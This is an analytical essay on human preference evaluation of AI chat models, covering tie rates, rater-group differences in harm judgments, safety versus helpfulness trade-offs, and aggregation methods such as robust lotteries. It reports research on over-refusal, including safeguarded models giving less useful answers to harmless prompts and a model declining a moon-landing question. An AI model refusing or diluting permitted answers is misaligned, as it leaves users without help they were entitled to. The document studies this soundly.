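HUMAINE participants called a tie in 65% of their verdicts on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", but only 10% of those on the overall winner. The models may have been about equally safe, the conversations may not have raised safety questions, or participants may have been unable to judge safety.

Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models have converged on safety or open-ended conversations give people too little evidence to judge it. The second explanation is plausible because participants often chose subjects such as sports and cooking, where answers are rarely dangerous.

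The category is also broad, covering reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so a participant who found one model more honest and the other more careful might reasonably have called a tie. When participants did choose, they may have been choosing the model they liked better in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in this category and in every other one.

### Why ties are not evidence of safety

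A tie means only that the rater preferred neither answer, so both could be safe or both could be dangerous. A form with separate "both safe" and "both unsafe" options would at least record which kind of tie the rater meant.

Ties can also hide a serious but rare failure. Suppose that system A gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 200 conversations and system B never does. HUMAINE has 63 comparisons for an average pair of models, and there is a 73% chance that no dangerous answer would appear in that many. The safety verdicts could then all be ties, even if participants were perfect judges. If A held a million conversations a day, it would give 5,000 dangerous answers daily.

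An evaluator who sees no failures in $n$ independent conversations can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

So many ties also make differences between groups hard to detect. If 65% of the 63 verdicts on a pair are ties, about 22 decisive verdicts remain. If those were split evenly between two groups, the groups would have to differ by about 60 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

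A low tie rate can mislead too. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from Arena and found over 1,000 prompts that were simple greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner 79% of the time on these prompts, even though the answers often barely differed. Some of the HUMAINE votes that picked an overall winner may be equally arbitrary.

### Prompts that would separate the explanations

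Petrova and colleagues recommend comparing models in specialised scenarios, such as sensitive topics and requests for advice when the stakes are high. To learn why raters call ties, an evaluator could add control pairs in which qualified assessors agree that one answer is unsafe. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation for the ties | Real answers to prompts that raise safety questions | Control pairs with one unsafe answer |
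|---|---|---|
| The systems are about equally safe | Ties remain common | Raters reject the unsafe answer |
| Ordinary conversations seldom test safety | Ties become much rarer | Raters reject the unsafe answer |
| Raters cannot judge safety | Ties remain common, or choices are inconsistent | Raters often call a tie or choose the unsafe answer |

Even if the systems are about equally safe, the evaluator still has to check each one against a fixed standard, because both could be unsafe.

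HUMAINE's published data allow an easier first check. About 3,000 of its conversations concerned health, where a wrong answer can do harm. If participants declared a tie on safety much less often in those conversations than in ones about sports or cooking, the choice of subject would explain part of the 65% tie rate.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary raters miss errors. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check the answers to 2,143 mathematics prompts from Arena. In 23% of these comparisons, only one answer was right, and voters chose it only 74% of the time. False statements about drugs may be at least as hard to spot as mathematical errors.

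### Who calls a conversation unsafe

The most detailed evidence on group differences comes from studies in which people rated one output at a time instead of comparing two. These ratings measure how harmful people find an output, not which of two systems they prefer.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States to rate 350 conversations in which other people had tried to provoke unsafe answers from a chatbot. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, 104 remained, each of whom had rated all 350 conversations. There were 57 women and 47 men, with between 13 and 25 people from each of five ethnic groups.

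Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and violations of company policy. A single "yes" made a rater's verdict "unsafe". By this rule, just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation. Their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The majority rule may explain part of this gap, because a conversation counts as safe under it even if 40% of raters object.

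Measures of agreement within ethnic groups gave conflicting results. Latine raters agreed with each other most by one standard measure, but White raters did by two others. The groups are also too small to reliably detect modest differences between them. If the share of conversations each rater called unsafe varied across raters with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two groups of 22 people would have to differ by about 17 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, no matter how many conversations each person rated.

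Groups defined by combinations of characteristics are even smaller. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) estimates the effects of such combinations with a Bayesian model of safety ratings. For some rare combinations, the intervals are so wide that they allow a large effect in either direction.

### Who finds an image harmful

DIVE is a larger dataset of ratings of images that AI systems generated from written prompts. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited similar numbers of people from each of 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. The main analysis covers 637 raters and 31,980 ratings of 1,000 images, each shown with its prompt. Every image had ratings from at least 20 of the 30 groups.

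Raters scored each image twice on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", once for how harmful they found it themselves and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the probability that a member of the first group scores an image higher than a member of the second, with 50% meaning no difference.

| Groups compared | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
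|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18–27 and ages 44 and over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The gender and ethnic differences in personal harm are modest but probably real. Each person rated about 50 images, so the ratings are not independent. A rough calculation still puts both differences more than three standard errors from zero, even assuming a correlation of 0.3 between two ratings by the same person. The differences shrink when raters estimate what others would think, perhaps because they all then imagine a similar public.

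The age difference of 0.3 points is too small to matter. Rastogi and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for age, using a test that adjusts for the topic and raters' other characteristics. But an ordinary version of the test would have a standard error of about 0.4 points even if the ratings were independent, so the difference could easily be chance.

In HUMAINE, age affected the overall rankings more than ethnicity did, while in DIVE ethnicity mattered more than age in judgments of harm. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but the characteristic that most divides people on overall quality may not be the one that most divides them on harm.

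Rastogi and colleagues also measured how united each group was by dividing the agreement among its members by their agreement with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means members agree with one another no more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for the youngest raters and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.39 for young Black raters. A model with separate adjustments for age and ethnicity could miss such a pattern. Only three of the study's 41 ratios, those for Black raters as a whole and for the two younger age bands of Black raters, stayed significant after a correction for multiple tests.

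To see how group differences would affect an ordinary safety review, the researchers repeatedly drew a panel of five ratings from one group and another five from everyone else, and averaged each panel's ratings. They counted the images that one panel would usually flag and the other would usually pass. Women flagged 9 to 14 images of each type that men passed, and also flagged most of the images that men flagged. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, the Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5–6%) that other raters passed.

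These percentages would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers took their images from a contest to provoke unsafe outputs and prioritized those on which earlier raters had disagreed.

### From single ratings to a choice between two outputs

One group can find every output more harmful than another group does and still prefer the same system. Suppose men give system A's image a harm score of 2 and system B's a 3, while women give them 3 and 4. Women are stricter, but both groups consider A's image safer. If every rater chose the less harmful image, men and women would vote the same way in the pairwise comparison.

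Groups will have opposite preferences only if they object to different things. Suppose A's image contains an ethnic stereotype and B's contains violence. If one group rates the harm of A's image 4 and B's 2, while another rates them 2 and 3, the first group will choose B and the second will choose A.

DIVE provides stronger evidence that groups of raters differ in strictness than that they have opposed preferences. For example, women and men flagged overlapping sets of images, which suggests that women mainly applied a lower threshold. But the gaps between groups also depended on the content. Age groups barely differed on explicit and violent images, while the youngest raters flagged more of the biased images than older raters did. Raters could therefore disagree about two systems that fail in different ways, even if most people agree about which failures are bad.

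The effect sizes do not carry over to pairwise comparisons. A 57% chance of giving a higher harm score does not mean that 57% of Black raters would reject a particular system. The studies are more useful for deciding which raters to recruit, and they suggest including prompts that could produce several kinds of harm. An evaluator can also combine scoring with pairwise comparison by asking each rater to score both outputs and then choose between them. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of the rater's general strictness, and the individual scores still show whether both outputs are unacceptable.

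### A comparison of two sets of principles

An earlier experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), compared two models on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers asked 1,002 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They then used a method called Constitutional AI to train one model to follow the public's written principles and another to follow those of the developer, Anthropic. The training was otherwise the same.

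The researchers chose principles that had support across different opinion groups. They sorted the participants into two groups by their votes, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement that 90% of one group and 30% of the other supported would score $0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.27$. The cut-off was about 0.72, which requires around 85% support in each group if the two groups agree equally. The procedure therefore removed the most divisive ideas before training began.

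To compare the models, paid raters in the United States conversed with two at once and chose the response they preferred at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour. There were 500 comparisons for each pair of models, including pairs with Claude Instant 1.2, an existing Anthropic model whose score the researchers set to zero:

| Quality | Public principles | Developer's principles |
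|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (the published table calls it "harmfulness") | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

On the usual scale, the 2-point gap in helpfulness corresponds to a 50.3% win rate for the developer's version. This is a null result, though not a very precise one. With 500 independent votes on each of three pairs, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 13 points, so the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 47% to 54%.

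The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. A 22-point gap means a win rate of about 53%. The researchers call this "only just statistically significant", but their abstract describes the models' performance as equivalent. By the calculation above, the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant at the 5% level.

Even the direction of the result is unclear. The text describes the score as a measure of harmlessness, which would favour the developer's version, but then concludes that people found that version slightly more helpful. If the table's label is right and a higher score means more harmful, the result favours the public version.

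The evaluation includes no results by rater group, which matters because the models behaved differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on public principles explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. Some raters may have liked the direct answer and others the caution, and their votes could have cancelled out. But strong opposition between groups would be somewhat surprising, because the researchers deliberately chose principles with broad support. They could have checked by asking the raters to vote on some of the original statements, using those votes to assign each rater to an opinion group, and comparing the groups' choices.

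### Political slant

People's preferences about political answers are likely to conflict. Jung and colleagues identified 1,158 Arena prompts about political or historical disputes. Only 6% of the answers took a position, and nearly all the rest presented several viewpoints. Answers that took a position won 54% of 81 decisive comparisons against answers that presented several viewpoints, with a 95% interval from 44% to 65%.

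The reported p-value of 0.25 is from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.5. With 81 votes, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a margin of about 16 points, so the result does not rule out a substantial overall preference. Voters who agreed with the position and voters who opposed it could also have had different preferences that the overall result does not show, but Jung and colleagues had no information about the voters' politics.

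*Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) describes a larger study that did record participants' party. In it, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements comparing the political slant of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

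This agreement is about how the answers lean, not which ones people prefer. A Democrat and a Republican could both say that A leans further left than B and choose different systems for that reason. When researchers instructed the models to be neutral, users, particularly Republicans, perceived less slant, and average reported satisfaction rose. To find out whether the parties have opposing preferences, an evaluator would have to ask people both which answer is more slanted and which they prefer, and report both results by party.

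### Refusals and the cost of caution

A comparison of refusals has to distinguish how much a system withholds from how it does so. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, uses five types of response: refusing directly, explaining the refusal, redirecting the user, giving only general information without saying that anything is being held back, and complying in full. If one system refuses bluntly and another gives a vague answer, a vote for the vague answer could reflect its tone or the small amount of information it gives. Comparing two refusals that withhold the same information would isolate the effect of tone.

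Safety training can also make answers to harmless requests less useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this cost in six languages by comparing four models with versions whose tendency to refuse the researchers had removed. They used prompts that look sensitive but are harmless. For users of language $L$, they define the cost as

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{the version without safeguards wins on helpfulness} \mid L).$$

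Safeguards reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages than in English. Refusals explained much of this reduction on the prompts closest to being unsafe. On other prompts, the safeguarded models usually answered but gave less practical or less complete information, which a count of refusals would miss.

The judge was a language model, so the results describe how the systems behave in different languages, not what speakers of those languages prefer. They still matter for human studies, because differences in how safeguards work in each language may be another reason why language groups vote differently.

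The model Qwen3 seemed to lose little helpfulness in several languages, but a separate test showed that its safeguards were less effective in those languages. A system can therefore do well in a helpfulness vote because it fails to refuse when it should.

### How one vote can mix caution and compliance

Raters asked to choose the more helpful answer may want different things. Suppose a user asks about taking two medicines together. System A gives full instructions, while system B gives less detail and recommends asking a pharmacist. Some raters will choose A for its information and others B for its caution, but the form records both as votes on helpfulness.

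A simple model separates the two. Let $\Delta I$ be the extra useful information in A's answer and $\Delta R$ its extra risk. If rater $i$ gives information a weight of $h_i$ and risk a weight of $c_i$, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = h_i\,\Delta I - c_i\,\Delta R.$$

Suppose answer A is one unit more informative than answer B and one unit riskier. If half the raters give information a weight of 1.5 and risk a weight of 0.5, they choose A 73% of the time. If the other half have the opposite weights, they choose A 27% of the time, and the overall vote is evenly split. The vote would also be evenly split if every rater gave both a weight of 1 and chose each answer half the time. The first population might want two systems or an adjustable setting, while the second might prefer one answer that is both informative and careful.

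Changing the prompts helps separate these cases. On a harmless request, $\Delta R$ is zero, so only the wish for information affects the choice. The information-minded raters would then choose A 82% of the time and the cautious ones 62% of the time. In the population where everyone is torn, each rater would choose A 73% of the time. The evaluator can isolate caution similarly by comparing two equally informative answers, only one of which includes a needed warning.

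Yoon and colleagues point out that a helpful answer to an unsafe request would itself be harmful, so helpfulness scores on such requests are hard to interpret. For plainly dangerous requests, an evaluator can instead check whether each system refused, and use pairwise votes only to compare refusals that meet the safety standard.

### Safety as a preference and safety as a standard

Researchers who study disagreement about harm argue that evaluators should not use averages that hide a minority's reports. Aroyo and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct safety label, because people's experiences affect what they recognise as unsafe. Suppose an image demeans a group that makes up 10% of the population, and everyone in the group notices this but nobody else does. A majority of five randomly chosen raters would flag the image less than 1% of the time. With a larger random sample, a majority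 would be even less likely to flag it.

This approach could let any single group veto an image. If each of 30 groups had a 5% chance of mistakenly flagging a harmless image, and the errors were independent, at least one group would flag it 79% of the time. Evaluators can check a group's flag with new raters and ask raters for their reasons. DIVE includes 5,372 written comments, which could help an evaluator tell whether a rater misunderstood the image or saw a stereotype that others missed.

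The opposing view is that evidence or policy should set the standard for safety. Whether a dose of medicine is dangerous doesn't depend on how many people like the answer that recommends it, and users may prefer a confident, detailed answer that could hurt them. This concern is consistent with DICES, where the crowd called some conversations safe that experts called unsafe, and with Arena, where many voters failed to choose the correct mathematical answer.

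But experts apply standards that someone chose. The questions in DICES cover political affiliation and the promotion of brands and celebrities as well as serious harm. A rater who sees nothing unsafe in a product recommendation may disagree with the company's policy, so the 30% gap does not show that the crowd missed danger in 30% of conversations.

In DIVE, raters trained in safety policy often passed images in the "bias" category that the more diverse raters considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the difference. Their comparison also used the higher of each diverse rater's two harm scores, which makes those raters look stricter.

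The two views fit different questions:

| Question | Who is best placed to answer | What pairwise votes can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer recommend a dangerous dose? | Medical experts, using evidence | Whether users notice the danger |
| Does the answer break a stated rule? | Assessors trained to apply the rule | Whether users like the answers that follow it |
| Does the image demean a particular group? | Enough members of that group, with their results reported separately | Which of two images they find worse |
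| Which of two refusals is more respectful? | The people who will receive them | The main evidence, analysed by group |
| How much should a system say about a legal but risky activity? | Those responsible for the policy, after considering evidence and users' views | How much caution each group wants |

The public can also help set a standard without judging whether each answer meets it. In the experiment by Huang, Liao and colleagues, members of the public voted on general principles before the researchers trained and tested the model. Trained assessors could then check whether its answers followed those principles. A majority might still vote for a principle that harms a minority, and requiring support from every opinion group protects that minority only if it is identified as a separate group. The researchers found only two groups, so a small population with distinctive concerns could easily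 have been included in one of them.

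## Reporting results and choosing a system when groups disagree

Readers who learn only that two systems split the vote evenly cannot tell whether to buy the cheaper one or to offer both. A report on the 544-vote study would give them what they need if it contained the following, with invented figures for recruitment and ties:

| Item | Entry for the 544-vote study |
|---|---|
| Raters | 690 adults in the United Kingdom from an online panel, 330 of them under 35; one comparison each |
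| Prompts | The same list for both age groups |
| Overall result | A won 272, B won 272, 146 ties; without ties, A's win rate was 50.0% (95% interval 45.8% to 54.2%) |
| Under 35 | 55.9% (49.9% to 61.7%), 58 ties |
| 35 and over | 44.1% (38.3% to 50.1%), 88 ties |
| Difference between the groups | 11.8 points (3.4 to 20.1) |
| Planned analysis | The difference between the two age groups; all other comparisons exploratory |
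| Smallest detectable difference | 12 points, with 80% power at the 5% level |

Evaluators often leave out the last entry, although readers need it to interpret a null result. They can calculate it by solving the earlier sample-size formula for the difference $D$. For a group that cast 5% of the 544 votes, it is about 28 points, so "no difference found" would mean very little. The calculation should use the number of votes, not the observed difference, because power based on the observed difference only restates the p-value. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting AI evaluations, also has evaluators report how they handled multiple comparisons and optional stopping, and how they checked assumptions such as independence.

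In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that a claim about preferences needs a stated human reference, the people whose judgements define success. They also point out that group results average to the overall result only if every person belongs to exactly one group. Results for women and for older people, for example, can't be averaged into an overall result, because older women belong to both groups.

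Evaluators who use a language model to predict votes they did not collect should report its accuracy for each group. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equal groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% and 80%. Its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 points.

### Wording for three outcomes

If the systems are equivalent in every group examined, the report could put it this way:

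> System A won 50.1% of 10,000 decisive votes (90% interval 49.3% to 50.9%). Its win rate was 50.4% among raters under 35 (49.2% to 51.6%) and 49.8% among older raters (48.6% to 51.0%). Both intervals lie inside the planned band of 48% to 52%, so the systems are equivalent to within 2 points in each age group. The study did not examine other groups.

This claim needs no correction for multiple tests, because every group has to pass. But adding groups makes it harder for all of them to pass. If two groups were truly indifferent, with 5,000 votes from each, each group would have a 76% chance of passing, but the chance of both passing would be only 58%. Raising that joint chance to 80% would take about 6,650 votes per group.

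An inconclusive search needs different wording:

> System A won 50.7% of 544 decisive votes (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). Its win rate was 5.1 points higher among raters under 35 than among older raters (95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 13.5 points higher). The study could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. It does not establish a difference between the age groups or rule out one large enough to matter.

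For opposed preferences that a second study has confirmed:

> An earlier study suggested that the age groups preferred different systems. In a new study using the same prompts, A won 56.1% of 544 decisive votes from raters under 35 (95% interval 51.9% to 60.2%) and 44.1% of 544 from older raters (40.0% to 48.3%). Younger raters preferred A and older raters preferred B (Gail–Simon p = 0.003). A's overall win rate of 50.1% depends on having recruited equal numbers from each group. In both groups, about 44% of votes went against the group's preference.

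The last sentence discourages readers from treating the result as a fact about every young or older person.

### Choosing among three systems

Once the evaluator has established that groups disagree, someone still has to decide what to offer. Suppose that a company can choose among systems A, B and C, and that 60% of its users are young. The table gives the win rate of the first system in each pair:

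| Pair | Younger users | Older users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| A against C | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| C against B | 80% | 40% | 64% |

Averaging each system's win rates against the other two gives a simpler picture:

| System | Younger users | Older users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 25% | 58% |
| B | 15% | 70% | 37% |
| C | 55% | 55% | 55% |

If the company goes by the population-weighted win rate, it will offer A. C would come first if younger users made up between about 27% and 55% of the total, and B would come first below that. Post-stratification can apply the weights accurately, but whether to count users, conversations or the customers the company hopes to attract is a value judgement. If younger people are 60% of users but have only half the conversations, A comes first when users are counted and C when conversations are. The report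 should therefore show the result under each plausible set of weights. The winner by votes may also not have the highest average utility, which Aiyer and Shao try to recover.

Choosing the system with the best result in its worst-off group means choosing C, which wins 55% in both groups, while A wins only 25% among older users. This choice goes against the preference of younger users, who are the majority and prefer A to C in 70% of comparisons.

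The company could instead offer both A and B, so that each group has its favourite. It would then have to run, test and support two systems. Assigning systems by age would still give many people the one they like less, since 20% of older users' votes favour A over B. Letting users choose avoids this if they can tell which system suits them after trying both. But many people never change a default setting, so the company still needs a rule for choosing the default.

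### Robust lotteries

A maximal lottery is the equilibrium mix of systems described earlier, which no rival beats on average. Among all users in the example, A beats both B and C, so the maximal lottery always draws A. Older users then get A, which wins only 20% of their comparisons against B.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proposes robust lotteries to limit such losses. The analyst estimates win rates for each group and then chooses the mix with the best worst-case result. A radius $\rho$ sets how much weight can move between groups. If $w^0$ contains the groups' original shares, $p_i$ is the probability of drawing system $i$, and $P_g(i,j)$ is the rate at which $i$ beats $j$ in group $g$ (one half when $i=j$), the mix solves

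$$\max_p\;\min_{w:\,\frac12\sum_g|w_g-w_g^0|\le\rho}\;\min_j\;\sum_g w_g\sum_i p_i\,P_g(i,j).$$

In the example, the best mix moves from A towards C as the radius grows:

| Radius | Possible share of younger users | Best mix | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | A always | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 70% | A always | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40% to 80% | 75% A, 25% C | 47% |
| 1 | 0% to 100% | 25% A, 75% C | 35% |

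With a radius of 1, the mix wins at least 35% of the time against any rival in either group. Always choosing C guarantees only 30%, because younger users strongly prefer A to C.

If one system at least ties with every rival in every group, it can make up the whole mix. Adding inferior copies of a system doesn't change the other systems' probabilities, so a developer can't crowd out competitors by entering many weak versions. The calculation is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly, and the analyst can add a limit on average running cost. When Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena votes by language, the maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version with a radius of 1 also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

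The method needs a group label for every vote and enough votes on each pair within each group. If a group has never compared two systems, the method records an even split, which treats missing data as indifference.

Noise in small groups is a more serious problem. Suppose ten groups have identical preferences, and nine of them supply 2,500 votes each on a pair while the tenth supplies 25. The small group will appear worst off about 44% of the time, and when it does, its win rate will on average be about 9 points too low. The company might then change its choice for everyone to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Setting a minimum number of votes per group, using partial pooling and checking the result on held-back votes all reduce this risk.

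Khalaf and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of sampling error in the groups' shares, but it treats the win rates within each group as known. For their 37,109 Arena votes in four languages, the bound gives a radius of about 0.024 at 95% confidence. A larger radius therefore needs a different justification, such as uncertainty about future users or a decision to protect the worst-off group.

They present the systems in the mix as a pluralistic set of winners. In the example, however, the mix leaves out B, the older users' favourite. The method assumes the company draws a system without regard to the user's group, and B would do very badly whenever a younger user received it. If users can choose for themselves, A and B are a better pair to offer than A and C.

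### Pluralistic leaderboards

Haghtalab and colleagues design a ranking for users who will try the first few systems and keep the one they like best. Their criterion, local stability, requires that for every shortlist of the top $k$ systems, no more than $1/k$ of users prefer the same excluded system to everything on the shortlist. In their divided population from the first section, a shortlist of *a*, *b* and *c* fails because 40% of users prefer *f* to all three, and the limit is 33%. The shortlist passes if *f* replaces *c*.

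The criterion protects only large groups, and the shorter the shortlist, the larger a group must be. In the company's example, if each user has a fixed ranking, any two of the three systems would pass, even B and C, which leave out the majority's favourite. At most 70% of younger users and 20% of older users can prefer A to both, which makes 50% of all users, exactly the limit. With a shortlist of one, every choice passes.

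To build a shortlist, the algorithm fills about half the places with systems that serve a sample of users well. It then sets aside the satisfied users and fills about half the remaining places with systems that serve the other users well, repeating this until the list is full. A user counts as satisfied if they like their favourite among the newly chosen systems at least as much as their favourite in roughly a quarter or more of the alternative sets the algorithm considered. The algorithm needs no group labels, so it can represent latent groups.

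The method does require many comparisons from each user. The platform must choose them based on earlier answers, so the method can't run on stored votes. The number of comparisons per user grows with the length of the shortlist and with the inverse square of the permitted estimation error. Reducing that error from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the comparisons by at least 25.

The proven guarantee is also much weaker than the criterion. It limits the dissatisfied share to about $16/k$, which is no restriction for shortlists of 16 or fewer. The best proven factor for a full ranking is four times larger, so the guarantee places no restriction on the first 64 places.

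The new rankings did far better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues created users whose rankings clustered around the Arena rankings for 20 types of prompt. The top five systems on the Bradley–Terry leaderboard failed the criterion in two of the three simulated populations, while the new rankings met it at every length. But the differences among these users came from differences between tasks, so the experiment does not show how much real people would gain.

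### Small portfolios of rankings

Moondra and colleagues look for a few rankings that together predict most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the losing system a win probability of at most $\lambda$, the allowed error. The greedy version of their method starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes until the set covers a target share, such as 95%. It may use more rankings than necessary, by a factor that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of votes. An integer program can find the smallest set but may take far longer. Both versions need only stored votes and a way to group them, such as by language and task.

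In the company's example, suppose all three pairs receive the same number of votes and the allowed error is 0.25. The overall ranking covers no votes, because its strongest prediction is only 64%. The two age groups' rankings together cover 55% of votes, made up of every vote between A and B and the votes for C over B. These include younger users' votes for B over A, which count as covered because the older users' ranking predicts them. The increase from 0% to 55% therefore overstates how well the rankings describe the people who voted.

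The method also tends to select rankings from small groups, whose exaggerated score gaps produce confident predictions. With an allowed error of 0.05, the greedy portfolio for Arena contains seven rankings, including those for Latin prompts, Arabic creative writing and Hungarian creativity. A company would have trouble building a product around these rankings. Fitting the rankings on some votes and measuring coverage on others would show how much of this selection reflects noise.

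To choose systems instead of rankings, Moondra and colleagues estimate how each voter would have judged systems the voter never saw, giving more weight to rankings that predicted the voter's one recorded choice. With an allowed error of 0.20, six systems from the greedy method cover 61% of votes, six from the integer program cover 39%, and the top six overall cover 21%. These figures may not be comparable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 10.6% of votes in the overall list but 16.2% in the integer program's list, and one system's coverage should not depend on which list it heads.

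### Leaderboards that users define

A company whose users have unusual tasks can set its own weights. Jung and colleagues built an interface that divides Arena prompts into 400 narrow categories within 53 broader ones. People using the interface select the categories they care about, give some of them extra weight, read sample prompts and see how the ranking changes. Rankings can differ greatly between categories. None of the eight Claude models is in the overall top 20, but three are in the top five for data processing and analysis.

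Ten people with experience of AI models tried the interface in 45-minute sessions. One ignored a model's 100% win rate because the category had so few votes, and another added related categories to get a larger sample. Less careful users could keep adjusting the weights until their favourite came first. Users should set the weights before seeing the ranking, just as evaluators should name their groups before collecting votes. The weights apply only to prompts, so the result still reflects the tastes of the people who visit Arena.

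### When preference is the wrong guide

All these methods treat votes as evidence of what people should get, which is a mistake if one group prefers B because it flatters them or helps with dangerous requests. Jung and colleagues suggest using different measures for different prompts, such as correctness for mathematics. A company can also set minimum standards for accuracy and safety, and use preferences only to choose among the systems that meet them. The standards should target the harmful behaviour itself, so that a ban on false reassurance doesn't exclude a system merely for its friendly tone.

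A robust lottery can include a minimum benchmark score, but the minimum applies to the mix's average, so a safe system could compensate for an unsafe one. The company should remove the unsafe system before calculating anything, even if it would never have entered the mix. In the example with a radius of 1, B has no share, yet removing it changes the best mix from 25% A and 75% C to 50% of each. C gets a larger share when B is included because C does better than A against B among older users. Leaving B in would therefore let a preference for unsafe answers influence the choice between two safe systems.
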